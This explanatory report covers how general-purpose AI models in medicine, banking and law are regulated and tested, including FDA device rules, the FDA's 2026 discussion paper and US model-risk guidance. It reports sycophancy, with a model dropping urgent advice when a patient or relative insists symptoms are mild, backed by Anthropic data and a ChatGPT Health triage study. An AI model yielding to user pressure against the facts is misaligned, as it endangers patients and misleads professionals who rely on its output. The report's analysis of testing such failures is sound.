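# General-purpose AI models in medicine, finance and law: who tests for failures and who is responsible

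## How does one AI model come under several sets of rules?

A general-purpose AI model, also called a foundation model, is one that a company trains on a broad body of data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. The same model can sort patients by urgency, draft a bank's assessment of a borrower and summarise case law, and different rules govern each of these jobs. Legislators and regulators wrote most of those rules for medical devices, banks and lawyers before such models existed.

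Older AI fitted those rules more easily because each system had one job. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a task-specific system. They take past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, train a model to reproduce those outcomes, and check it against cases they held back. A language model's developer starts without such a task, hiding words in an enormous quantity of text and training the model to fill them in. The model forms an internal representation of language that is useful for many tasks it wasn't trained to do. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines general-purpose models similarly, by their "significant generality", their competence across distinct tasks, and the possibility of building them into many other systems.

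### The supply chain

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages a model goes through before it reaches users. The developer, meaning the company that trains and supplies the model, first gathers and filters data. Pre-training, in which the model learns to fill gaps in the data, then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, people write sample answers and rate the model's output, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. This stage includes safety training, which uses the same methods to train the model to decline dangerous requests or direct a user to a professional.

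Engineers often use "base model" only for a model that has been pre-trained and not trained further. Hospitals and banks seldom deal with models in that state, so from here on "base model" means the model as its developer supplies it, including its safety training.

Most developers sell access to their models through an online interface (API) that lets a customer's software send text to the developer's computers and get text back. Some instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it.

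The product builder is the firm that turns the base model into something a hospital, bank or law firm can buy. It writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every question and that users normally do not see. It may add retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and attaches them to the question. It may also fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) cites two firms that fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data. In such arrangements the developer supplies both the model and the computing power for fine-tuning, so the finished product is partly joint work.

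The deployer, at the end of the chain, is the organisation that uses the product in its work. Authors and statutes use different terms for these roles. In EU law, the product builder is a downstream provider. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call the product builder the deployer and the bank or hospital the user.

Each party can generally see and control only the components it manages itself, as Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out. For a typical product that runs through an API, the division looks roughly like this:

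| Stage | Who controls it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on broad data | Developer | Developer; others see what it publishes |
| Safety training | Developer | Developer; others see only the resulting behaviour |
| Access through the API | Developer | Product builder sees inputs and outputs, but not the model's workings |
| Instructions and retrieval | Product builder | Product builder; the developer sees at most the text that reaches its computers |
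| Fine-tuning | Product builder chooses the data; the developer often runs the computation | Each sees its own part |
| Use | Deployer | Deployer; others learn what it reports |

Open weights let outsiders inspect a model, but Neumann and Singh note that the software around it may remain closed.

### One model, three products and a chatbot

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a developer sells access to a model, M, to three product builders. The first makes a symptom-triage product for a hospital. Patients type in their symptoms, and the product suggests whether they need an ambulance, an appointment or rest. The second makes an assistant for a bank that uses a company's accounts to draft a credit memo, which the bank's credit committee will use to decide whether to lend. The third sells a law firm a research tool that finds cases and drafts a note on what they establish. A nurse, a credit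 analyst and a lawyer would see little in common between these products, and might not know that all three send their text to M.

The developer knows a good deal about M's weaknesses but perhaps nothing about triage at this hospital, and the hospital, which knows its patients, may never have heard of those weaknesses. Reed and colleagues find this mismatch throughout the AI supply chain and give several reasons for it. Companies keep what they know about a model's risks confidential, the party that created a risk sometimes hasn't noticed it, and some risks appear only when one company's component is combined with another's.

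Professional use of AI is already common, at least in medicine. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of US physicians reported at least one use of AI in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%), while 17% used AI to assist diagnosis. The questions covered AI of every kind, so the share using general-purpose models is at most 72%.

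Many people take their questions directly to a general chatbot instead of a hospital, bank or law firm. In a poll by KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). Their purposes include diagnosing themselves and understanding laboratory results (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026).

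More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgets, investments and other money matters, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). Since May 2026, some paying users in the United States have been able to connect their bank accounts so that the answers draw on their balances and debts. OpenAI says the service is "not a replacement for professional financial advice".

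Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports on a random sample of a million conversations with its chatbot, Claude. In about 6% of them, people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. Of those conversations, 27% concerned health and wellness and 11% personal finance, while legal questions were a smaller category. People asked about medication doses, credit card debt and routes to immigration, and some said they had come to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional.

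On this fourth route, one company makes up the whole chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists OpenAI as a research lab, a model provider and a chatbot deployer. No separate firm has adapted the model to medicine or finance, and the answer goes directly to the person who acts on it, without passing through a hospital or bank. Whether a sector's rules apply then depends on the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities a regulator oversees and those it does not.

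### Where a failure begins

When one of M's products goes wrong, the cause may lie in the base model, in the adaptation or in the deployment.

Suppose that M tends to give way when a user objects. A patient with chest pain insists that it is only indigestion, and the triage product changes its advice from calling an ambulance to booking an appointment. Neither the product builder nor the hospital introduced this tendency, which could also soften a credit memo when the analyst complains or a research note when the lawyer wants a different answer. Anthropic found excessive agreement in 18% of guidance conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the rest. After it added training examples aimed at the problem, the rate in relationship advice halved from one model to the next, but Anthropic could not attribute the drop to the examples alone because so much else had changed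 between the models. A shared failure is a fault like this one, which begins in the base model and can appear in every product that uses it.

The bank's problem might come from how M was adapted. If the product builder set up retrieval badly, the software might fetch last year's accounts. M would summarise them accurately, but the credit committee would read about a healthy company that has since lost its largest customer. A better model would not prevent this, because it would receive the same outdated accounts.

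At the law firm, a failure can begin in deployment even when the model and the product both work as intended. The builder designed the research tool for the law of England and Wales and says so in its documentation. An associate with a deadline uses the tool on a question of Scots law, and nobody checks the answer before it goes to the client.

The three origins are best read as kinds of cause, and a failure can have more than one. Neumann and Singh imagine an employee telling a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. One component looks up the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another classifies the situation as a mental health crisis. A language model then writes a response suited to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report on an employee who was only having a bad afternoon. This can happen without any single component failing badly.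 Similarly, M's readiness to agree might do little harm in triage until the product builder adds an instruction to reassure anxious patients.

### Products, firms and professionals

Regulators faced this problem with versatile tools long before AI. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares foundation models to a Swiss army knife. The rules for knives depend much more on how a knife is used than on the knife itself. Governments restrict carrying some knives in public, and airports keep them out of aircraft cabins. Licensing bodies decide who may operate on a patient, hospitals count the surgical instruments afterwards, and civil and criminal law deal with injuries.

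AI in medicine, finance and law comes under each sector's existing rules. Medicine mainly regulates products. A company that sells software to diagnose or treat patients may have to show a device regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that the product is safe and effective for its intended use. Finance mainly regulates firms. An authority such as the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises the bank, which is responsible for how it lends and advises, whatever software its staff use. Law mainly regulates professionals. A lawyer owes duties of competence and confidentiality to the client and of honesty to the court. These duties apply whether the lawyer's research came from a library or an AI model.

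Each field also has rules beyond its main ones. Doctors hold licences, for example, and some countries regulate law firms as well as lawyers. A single product can also come under several authorities. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes a tool that checks lung X-rays for cancer and contains another company's voice-recognition model. In the UK, the medicines and devices regulator assesses the tool's safety, the Care Quality Commission looks at the care the hospital gives with it, and the Information Commissioner's Office deals with the patients' data.

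So M's triage product may face the rules for medical devices, the bank's own risk controls cover the memo assistant, and the lawyer's professional duty covers the research tool. The rules in these three sectors don't usually apply to M itself. The EU's AI Act does place separate duties on the providers of general-purpose models, but it applies to all sectors.

Wang and colleagues think the emphasis on uses is broadly right, because a model that can write children's stories and draft contracts has no single purpose for a rule to protect. Its uses share only technical features, such as the amount of computation used in training, and these are a poor guide to harm. They expect rules aimed at the model to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They would still not excuse developers, who are few and powerful and keep control of the core of the system.

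Reed and colleagues consider the problem from the regulated firm's side. Regulation assumes that a firm can foresee and control the risks of its business. But when a supplier two steps up the supply chain holds much of the relevant knowledge, the firm may be answering for something it could not have discovered. Reed and colleagues would keep the firm primarily responsible, but would also hold its suppliers responsible according to what each knew and could have prevented.

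These positions conflict less than they appear to. A rule about triage can specify what a safe triage product does, which a rule about M could hardly do. But the hospital cannot retrain M, so if M's tendency to give way causes a fault, the hospital can only work around it, complain or buy something else.

### Detecting a failure and answering for it

Each end of the chain has its own kind of test. Model-level evaluation tests the base model apart from any particular product, often with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a tester might give M a thousand medical examination questions. Product-level evaluation tests the finished product, with its instructions, data sources and safeguards, for its intended use. A tester might give the triage product the words of a thousand real patients and compare its advice with what experienced clinicians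 decided.

Tests of the model and tests of the whole product can each miss failures that the other finds. Wang and colleagues observe that benchmark questions often bear little resemblance to the work people give a model, and results can change with the instructions or fine-tuning that a product builder adds later. A high exam score is therefore weak evidence that M will give good advice to a frightened patient who types in fragments. Tests of the whole product are closer to real use, but Neumann and Singh object that they mostly treat the product as a black box. The bank's testers may see that a memo is wrong without being able to tell whether M or the retrieval software caused the error.

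The company that can detect a failure may not be the one that answers for it. M's developer can test for excessive agreement across thousands of subjects and retrain the model, but the hospital has to explain itself to the patient. The bank's product builder is best placed to notice that its software fetches old accounts, but the bank's regulator will question the bank. The law firm has both roles, because its associate could have checked the answer and the firm owes the client a competent one.

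Brown argues that deployers need to know how suppliers developed a system in order to meet their own legal duties, and need a way to report faults to whoever can repair them. Both kinds of information pass between organisations in the same supply chain. A law firm that catches M giving way under pressure might tell its product builder, who might tell the developer. But the firm has no obvious way to warn the hospital, and probably doesn't know that the hospital uses M.

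## What must be tested before a general-purpose model is used in medicine?

No medical rule in the United States requires anyone to test a general-purpose model itself before a hospital uses it. The FDA reviews a product built on the model only if the law counts that product as a medical device. Whether a triage product counts as one depends largely on what the company that builds it intends it to do and who will read its answers.

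### When software counts as a device

Under federal law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA judges intent mainly from the maker's claims in labels and advertising. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition. These include software for supporting a health facility's administration, encouraging a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, keeping electronic patient records, and storing or displaying certain data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

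Congress also exempted some clinical decision support, which is software that helps a professional decide what to do about a patient. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
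4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so a product that advises patients cannot use it. Independent review is also difficult with a language model, because it can write convincing reasons that have little to do with how it reached its answer. A fluent explanation gives a nurse much less to check than a guideline that the product has retrieved and quoted.

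The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a professional one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The statute itself has not changed. The agency still considers that a professional who must act within minutes has no time to review a recommendation independently. It also relaxed its guidance on wellness products in January. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that the FDA still treats software that does count as a device the same way.

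Small differences in design can therefore move M's triage product across the boundary:

| Version of the product | Likely position in US law |
|---|---|
| Books appointments and sends reminders | Outside device law, as administrative support |
| Gives general advice on sleep and exercise | Outside, as wellness advice unrelated to disease |
| Suggests to a nurse how soon to see a patient with a sore throat, and shows the guideline | Exempt if it meets all four criteria |
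| Suggests to an emergency nurse which patient with chest pain to see first | Device, because the nurse has no time to review the basis |
| Assesses a photograph of a rash for a nurse | Device, because it analyses a medical image |
| Tells a patient whether to call an ambulance | Device, because it advises a patient |

All six versions could run on the same M. The product introduced earlier, which patients use themselves, is the last of them.

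### What the FDA has cleared so far

A product builder whose software is a device usually has to satisfy the FDA before selling it. The Congressional Research Service describes three classes of device, from low risk (Class I) to high risk (Class III). Most AI devices are in Class II and reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can instead go through the De Novo procedure. A Class III device needs premarket approval, for which the maker must supply clinical evidence.

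Reports conflict on whether the FDA has cleared any device that contains generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. In June 2026 UpDoc, a small digital health company, announced the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models. The law firm Steptoe traces the announcement to a clearance in December 2025. But in September a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a device with generative AI, though it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI component.

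In a letter dated 23 December 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc (K253281) as a Class II drug dose calculator. It helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A doctor or other professional sets the treatment plan, including the starting dose, the limits and the rule for changing the dose. The patient reports blood sugar readings, meals and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking, and the software calculates the next dose from the plan. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

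UpDoc compared its product with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator that patients type their readings into. It tested the software, its cybersecurity, and whether patients and professionals could use it without dangerous mistakes, but ran no clinical tests. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* also covers changes that UpDoc may make later without a new application, all of which must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose. Neither document mentions a language model.

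The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025, but the public record contains no finding about a language model. The company may well use one to hold the conversation. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) cites 2024 press coverage that UpDoc's technology ran on GPT-4 and Google models. The health department's statement is defensible if a "generative AI device" is one whose medical decision comes from the model, since UpDoc sets the dose by a fixed rule, but it is too broad if it means that no cleared product contains a language model.

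This design limits where the model can make errors but does not eliminate them. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, points out that the main danger is now a wrongly extracted fact rather than an invented dose. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the software records 150, the calculator will work out the correct dose for the wrong reading. M's triage product has no such fixed component. Innolitics expects that triage without fixed rules for when to send a patient to more urgent care will raise different safety questions and might need the De Novo route.

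Patients can use a generative AI device under FDA supervision before the agency has authorised it, which further qualifies MedTech Dive's statement that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. In an FDA pilot called TEMPO, companies can collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent. According to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, Limbic's product Unpacked uses a foundation model that the company can swap for another, and software checks each message before and after the model handles it.

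### The August 2026 discussion paper

In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, the FDA set out how it might test such products. The paper has no legal force, and the FDA states that it "does not represent draft or final guidance" or propose any change of policy. The agency also left open whether it has the legal powers to do what the paper describes. Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or several years away. After a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the main guidance took years, and companies used individual clearances to work out what the FDA would accept.

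The FDA would test the finished product that users see, "not the foundation model standing alone", as quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). This product-level evaluation would test M only as part of the triage product. M's developer could volunteer confidential information about the model, but the product builder would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective.

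How much testing a product needs would depend on its position on a risk grid with two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, from giving information that points to no particular action, to recommending a specific action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics reproduces some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, although both only provide information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is lower risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

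M's triage product would be rated towards the severe end, because it tells patients what to do and a mistake could kill. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating. The FDA might also rate a product for patients as riskier than an identical one for professionals, since patients are less able to spot a mistake. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that a product for generalists could likewise be rated as riskier than one for specialists. The agency would assess whole conversations, because a chat that starts with general information can end up telling someone what to do. It would also count sending every patient to hospital as a failure.

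Covington points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require, how the grid relates to Classes I to III, or which generative functions are devices.

**Benchmarking.** The FDA took the next step from the way medicine assesses doctors. Nobody tests a doctor on every patient they might meet, and nobody can test every sentence a patient might type. Testers would instead sample the abilities the product needs, choosing from ten elements according to its use and risk. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to M's triage product:

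| Element | What testers would probe | Possible test of the triage product |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Speed of escalation, resistance to false reassurance | A patient with chest pain insists it is indigestion |
| Staying within scope | Manipulation, gradual drift, needless refusals | A question about a cough turns into a request to change a heart drug |
| Handling uncertainty | False confidence, willingness to defer to a clinician | Symptoms fit both a harmless and a serious cause |
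| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups | A pregnant patient asks about a painkiller |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, settling on an answer too early | A patient mentions a headache but not that it began suddenly |
| Working with numbers | Doses, units, implausible values | A patient gives a temperature without saying which scale |
| Communication | Clarity, empathy, pressure on the user | A frightened patient misunderstands the first answer |
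| Reliability | Repeated runs, rewording, long conversations | "Tight chest" replaces "pressure on my chest" |
| Differences between groups | Demographics, dialect, accent, literacy | The same symptoms in standard English and in dialect |
| Acting through other software | Tool errors, human approval of irreversible steps | The booking system fails during an urgent request |

The product builder would fix the pass marks in advance. Clinicians or other experts independent of both the product builder and the model's developer would judge the answers. Another language model could also judge them if it met the same independence requirement. The FDA also lists weaknesses of public benchmarks: a model may have seen the questions in training, scores may bunch near the maximum, and the questions may not represent real patients.

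Ten good scores are weaker evidence about untested cases for a language model than for a trainee doctor. Examiners can assume that a trainee who recognises a heart attack in one description will recognise it in a slightly different one, but they have to check this for a model. The reliability tests partly address this problem.

**Clinical confirmation.** Good benchmark results may not carry over to a clinic, so the FDA describes five further methods, in rising order of rigour and patient exposure. In a retrospective evaluation, testers run the product on information from past patients. In shadow deployment, the product runs alongside normal care, but the people giving that care can't see its outputs. Trained actors can play patients. Clinicians can judge how the product handles real cases, with or without blinding. Finally, a prospective study follows patients who use the product, sometimes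 with random assignment to a control group. Not every device would need a prospective study. Where a question has no single right answer, the standard might be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician.

When a product holds conversations, a past record cannot show how the patient would have answered the product's questions, because it contains only the questions a nurse asked. Shadow deployment has a similar weakness if the patient never sees the product's replies. The sessions with actors are the earliest stage at which someone can challenge the product and see whether it backs down.

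Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, regards most of this as familiar verification and validation under new names. She sees a more basic omission in the FDA's failure to explain how to write a specification for a product whose outputs vary and may keep changing. Device makers normally derive their pass marks from a specification of what the product should do.

**Evidence before and after sale.** The FDA also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring once a product is in use. The company selling it might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance, including after the developer updates the model.

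Innolitics strongly favours exchanging premarket studies for monitoring after launch. A premarket study measures one version of a product in one group of people, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues for as long as people use the product and can catch failures nobody predicted. Innolitics sells services to companies that would save money under such a rule, but its argument that products change after they are studied is sound. Lenz is more cautious about whether the exchange will happen. The FDA has accepted the principle for other devices, but in her experience it has been reluctant to apply it, and parts of the monitoring scheme may need new legal powers.

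Monitoring is also poor at finding rare errors. Suppose that the triage product wrongly reassures one emergency patient in 200, and that emergencies make up 5% of its conversations, so the error occurs once in 4,000 conversations. Clinicians who review a random 1,000 conversations a month have about a 22% chance of seeing at least one case. A premarket test with 1,000 emergency cases would find about five, if the cases resembled real ones. Reviewers could concentrate on conversations about dangerous symptoms, but they would miss emergencies that neither the patient nor the product had recognised. Accepting less premarket testing in exchange for monitoring looks more reasonable for frequent, mild errors than for rare, fatal ones.

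### What the comments asked for

The FDA took comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, without which two companies could place similar products differently. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and foundation model providers, also fears that sharp steps between the cells of the grid might lead a company to design its product to stay just inside a lighter category instead of making it safer. It would not presume that a product is riskier because patients use it, and would ask who checks the output before anyone acts on it. M's triage product still does badly on that test, because nobody checks its advice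 before it reaches the patient.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also objects to the word "competency", because it could suggest a general ability like a person's. It prefers tests of defined tasks, such as gathering information and recognising when to escalate. Those tasks are already among the FDA's ten elements, so the disagreement is mostly about how far a good result should count as evidence of performance on untested tasks.

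Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the safety and performance of these devices to be the responsibility of technology companies, who they say are best equipped to evaluate them. Healthcare Dive reports the same division in an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices, in which medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting and device companies asked the FDA to keep to its existing rules. Accepting monitoring in place of premarket evidence depends on settling who will do the monitoring.

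The FDA had not turned the comments into policy by early November, when Reuter (2026) wrote in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency still planned to develop a policy on generative AI devices.

### Scribes, chatbots and hospitals' own checks

Much of the generative AI already used in medicine falls outside this system. An AI scribe, for example, listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The FDA acknowledges in its August paper that a scribe may not be a device, because it documents care rather than recommending it. Yet a scribe that leaves a penicillin allergy out of the note can harm the patient when a doctor next writes a prescription, as bad advice can. Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that, until the FDA clarifies its requirements, many companies are concentrating on administrative tools and other products that avoid device rules.

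The FDA doesn't currently oversee consumer chatbots either. About a third of American adults in KFF's poll had used them for health information. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and says it is meant to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat. Users can still describe their symptoms and ask whether to go to hospital.

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested how urgently ChatGPT Health advises people to seek care in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in *Nature Medicine*. Clinicians wrote 60 cases in 21 areas of medicine. The researchers presented each case in 16 versions and collected 960 responses. The versions varied details such as the patient's race and gender and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. In 52% of the responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the clinicians'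 standard required. It recognised typical strokes and severe allergic reactions, but for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended seeking care within 24 to 48 hours.

When a friend or relative minimised the symptoms in a borderline case, the odds that the recommendation changed were 11.7 times as high (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most changes were towards less urgent care. This resembles M's tendency to give way, but a test of the finished product cannot show that the base model caused it. The researchers found no significant effect of race or gender but could not rule out a clinically important one.

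The 960 responses came from only 60 cases, only some of them emergencies, so the 52% may not hold for emergencies in general. Written cases also leave out the confusion and missing details of real conversations, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. Still, the study shows that a widely available product could miss serious emergencies, a failure that the kind of premarket test the FDA describes would be designed to catch.

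Hospitals can run such tests themselves before they buy. A hospital might try the triage product on its own past cases, compare the results with its nurses' decisions, and then monitor the product in one department. These checks are largely voluntary because device law places its main duties on manufacturers. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked for bias. The survey mostly concerned models that predict one outcome, such as readmission, which are easier to check than a chatbot because each prediction turns out right or wrong.

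Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic centres like hers examine AI tools thoroughly. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but says this is "not always happening". A small hospital with no data scientists is less able to notice when a product stops working well.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also looks first at a product's intended purpose. It has said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but probably is one if a company adapts or directs it to a medical purpose. The rules would therefore cover the triage product but not M, as in the United States. Since 2024 the MHRA has also run the AI Airlock, in which the agency and companies work out how to test difficult products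 before they reach the market.

The two countries differ more on scribes. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, advised in April 2025 that scribes that use generative AI to summarise consultations are likely to be medical devices. But in the lowest risk class, the manufacturer declares compliance itself and registers the product with the MHRA, so a scribe can be a regulated device in Britain without any outside body having tested it.

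## What must a bank or financial firm test?

Banks in the United States and Britain do not need a regulator's approval before using a credit-memo assistant. Supervisors instead examine the bank, including how it chooses and checks the tools its staff rely on. US supervisors have described those checks in detail for statistical models since 2011. They revised the guidance in April 2026 but left out generative AI, so a US bank that uses M has general duties but no specific list of tests. British regulators concentrate on who in the firm is responsible for the result.

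### Model risk management

Banks have long used statistical models to price loans, detect fraud and estimate losses. A bank can lose money because a model is wrong, or because someone uses a sound model for a job it doesn't suit. Supervisors call both model risk. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017.

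To test a scorecard that estimates a borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, for example, a bank's validators would first check its conceptual soundness. They read the documentation, ask why each variable should predict default, and see whether the past loans in the data resemble the loans the bank makes now. Outcomes analysis then compares the predictions with what happened. If the scorecard gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 20 should default, and 50 defaults would point to a fault in the scorecard or a change in the economy. Ongoing monitoring repeats such checks as customers, markets and software change.

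People who did not build the model must challenge it at every stage. They need to know enough to criticise it and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

The 2011 guidance also covered models that banks buy. Vendors often keep their code secret, so supervisors told banks to ask vendors for test results and evidence of the design, and to rely more on their own tests of the output.

### Where the checks fail for M

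The validators of the credit-memo assistant can examine what the product builder added, such as the rules for which accounts the software fetches. They can't assess M's conceptual soundness in the same way, because they don't know most of what the developer trained it on, and M has no list of variables to review. It has a vast number of weights that nobody chose individually.

That puts more weight on outcomes analysis, which is also harder for a memo than for a scorecard. A memo contains no prediction to compare with events, and the bank's credit committee, not the assistant, decides whether to lend. Defaults are too rare to show much about the memos' quality. Suppose the bank lends to 400 companies and six of them (1.5%) default in a normal year. If poor memos raised the rate to 2%, the bank would expect eight defaults, but chance alone often moves the number by two or three.

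The bank could instead have the assistant write memos on old loans whose outcomes the bank already knows. But M's training data may include news reports of a borrower's collapse. Given the accounts from the year before the collapse, M might then write a negative memo because of those reports. The bank can't search the training data, so it would mistake hindsight for good analysis. Loans to private companies that never made the news are safer test cases, as are loans made after M's training ended.

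Monitoring depends on knowing when something has changed. If the developer replaces M with a new version, the bank has validated a model it no longer uses. The bank's contract with the product builder can require notice of such changes, but the builder can only pass on what the developer discloses.

The bank's validators can criticise M, but they cannot make its developer retrain it. They may also struggle to find an independent comparison. If they check the assistant against a rival product that also runs on M, both may give the same wrong answer because of a fault in M.

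### The April 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the three US agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC issued the new version as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2. The new guidance still covers conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis, monitoring and vendor products. RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a summary of the FDIC's letter, also lists independent challenge.

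The definition of a model is narrower than it was in 2011, when it covered any quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A model must now be a "complex" method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. The definition excludes simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories.

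The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many or complex models. They state that it sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". According to KPMG's *Model risk management*, supervisors can still criticise a bank when insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or to a breach of the law.

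The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions such as making payments, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". In a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, they add that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its controls for tools that the guidance doesn't cover. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, took the same position on 1 May. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports her view that the guidance covers traditional models and basic AI, while other risk-management practices should support the adoption of generative and agentic AI.

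The exclusion has a limited effect on the memo assistant. A memo is mostly text, so it might have fallen outside a definition based on quantitative estimates anyway, and no bank would face criticism merely for departing from the guidance. But the bank's validators can no longer cite the supervisors' own document when they ask a vendor for evidence. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, complains that bankers must now sort out many concerns about AI themselves.

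The line is also hard to draw inside a single product. Suppose M extracts figures from a company's accounts and an ordinary scorecard uses them to calculate the chance of default. The guidance covers the scorecard but not M. As with the insulin calculator that the FDA cleared, the calculation can be sound but start from a number that was extracted wrongly. A careful validator would test the extraction as part of checking the scorecard's data, but a bank could argue that the guidance excludes the extraction step.

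The agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". They do not appear to have issued it by August 2026.

### The US duties that remain

The exclusion leaves a bank's other obligations in place:

| Duty | What it asks of the bank | What it could mean for the memo assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and sound banking | Controls that suit the risks the bank takes | An analyst checks the memo's figures against the accounts |
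| Third-party risk management | Check a supplier before signing, monitor it and plan how to leave | The bank asks which base model the product uses and how it will learn of changes |
| Fair lending | No discrimination in credit on grounds such as race, sex, religion or age | The bank compares memos on identical accounts with different owners' names |
| Reasons for refusing credit | Give specific and accurate reasons | The committee can trace each reason to the borrower's records |

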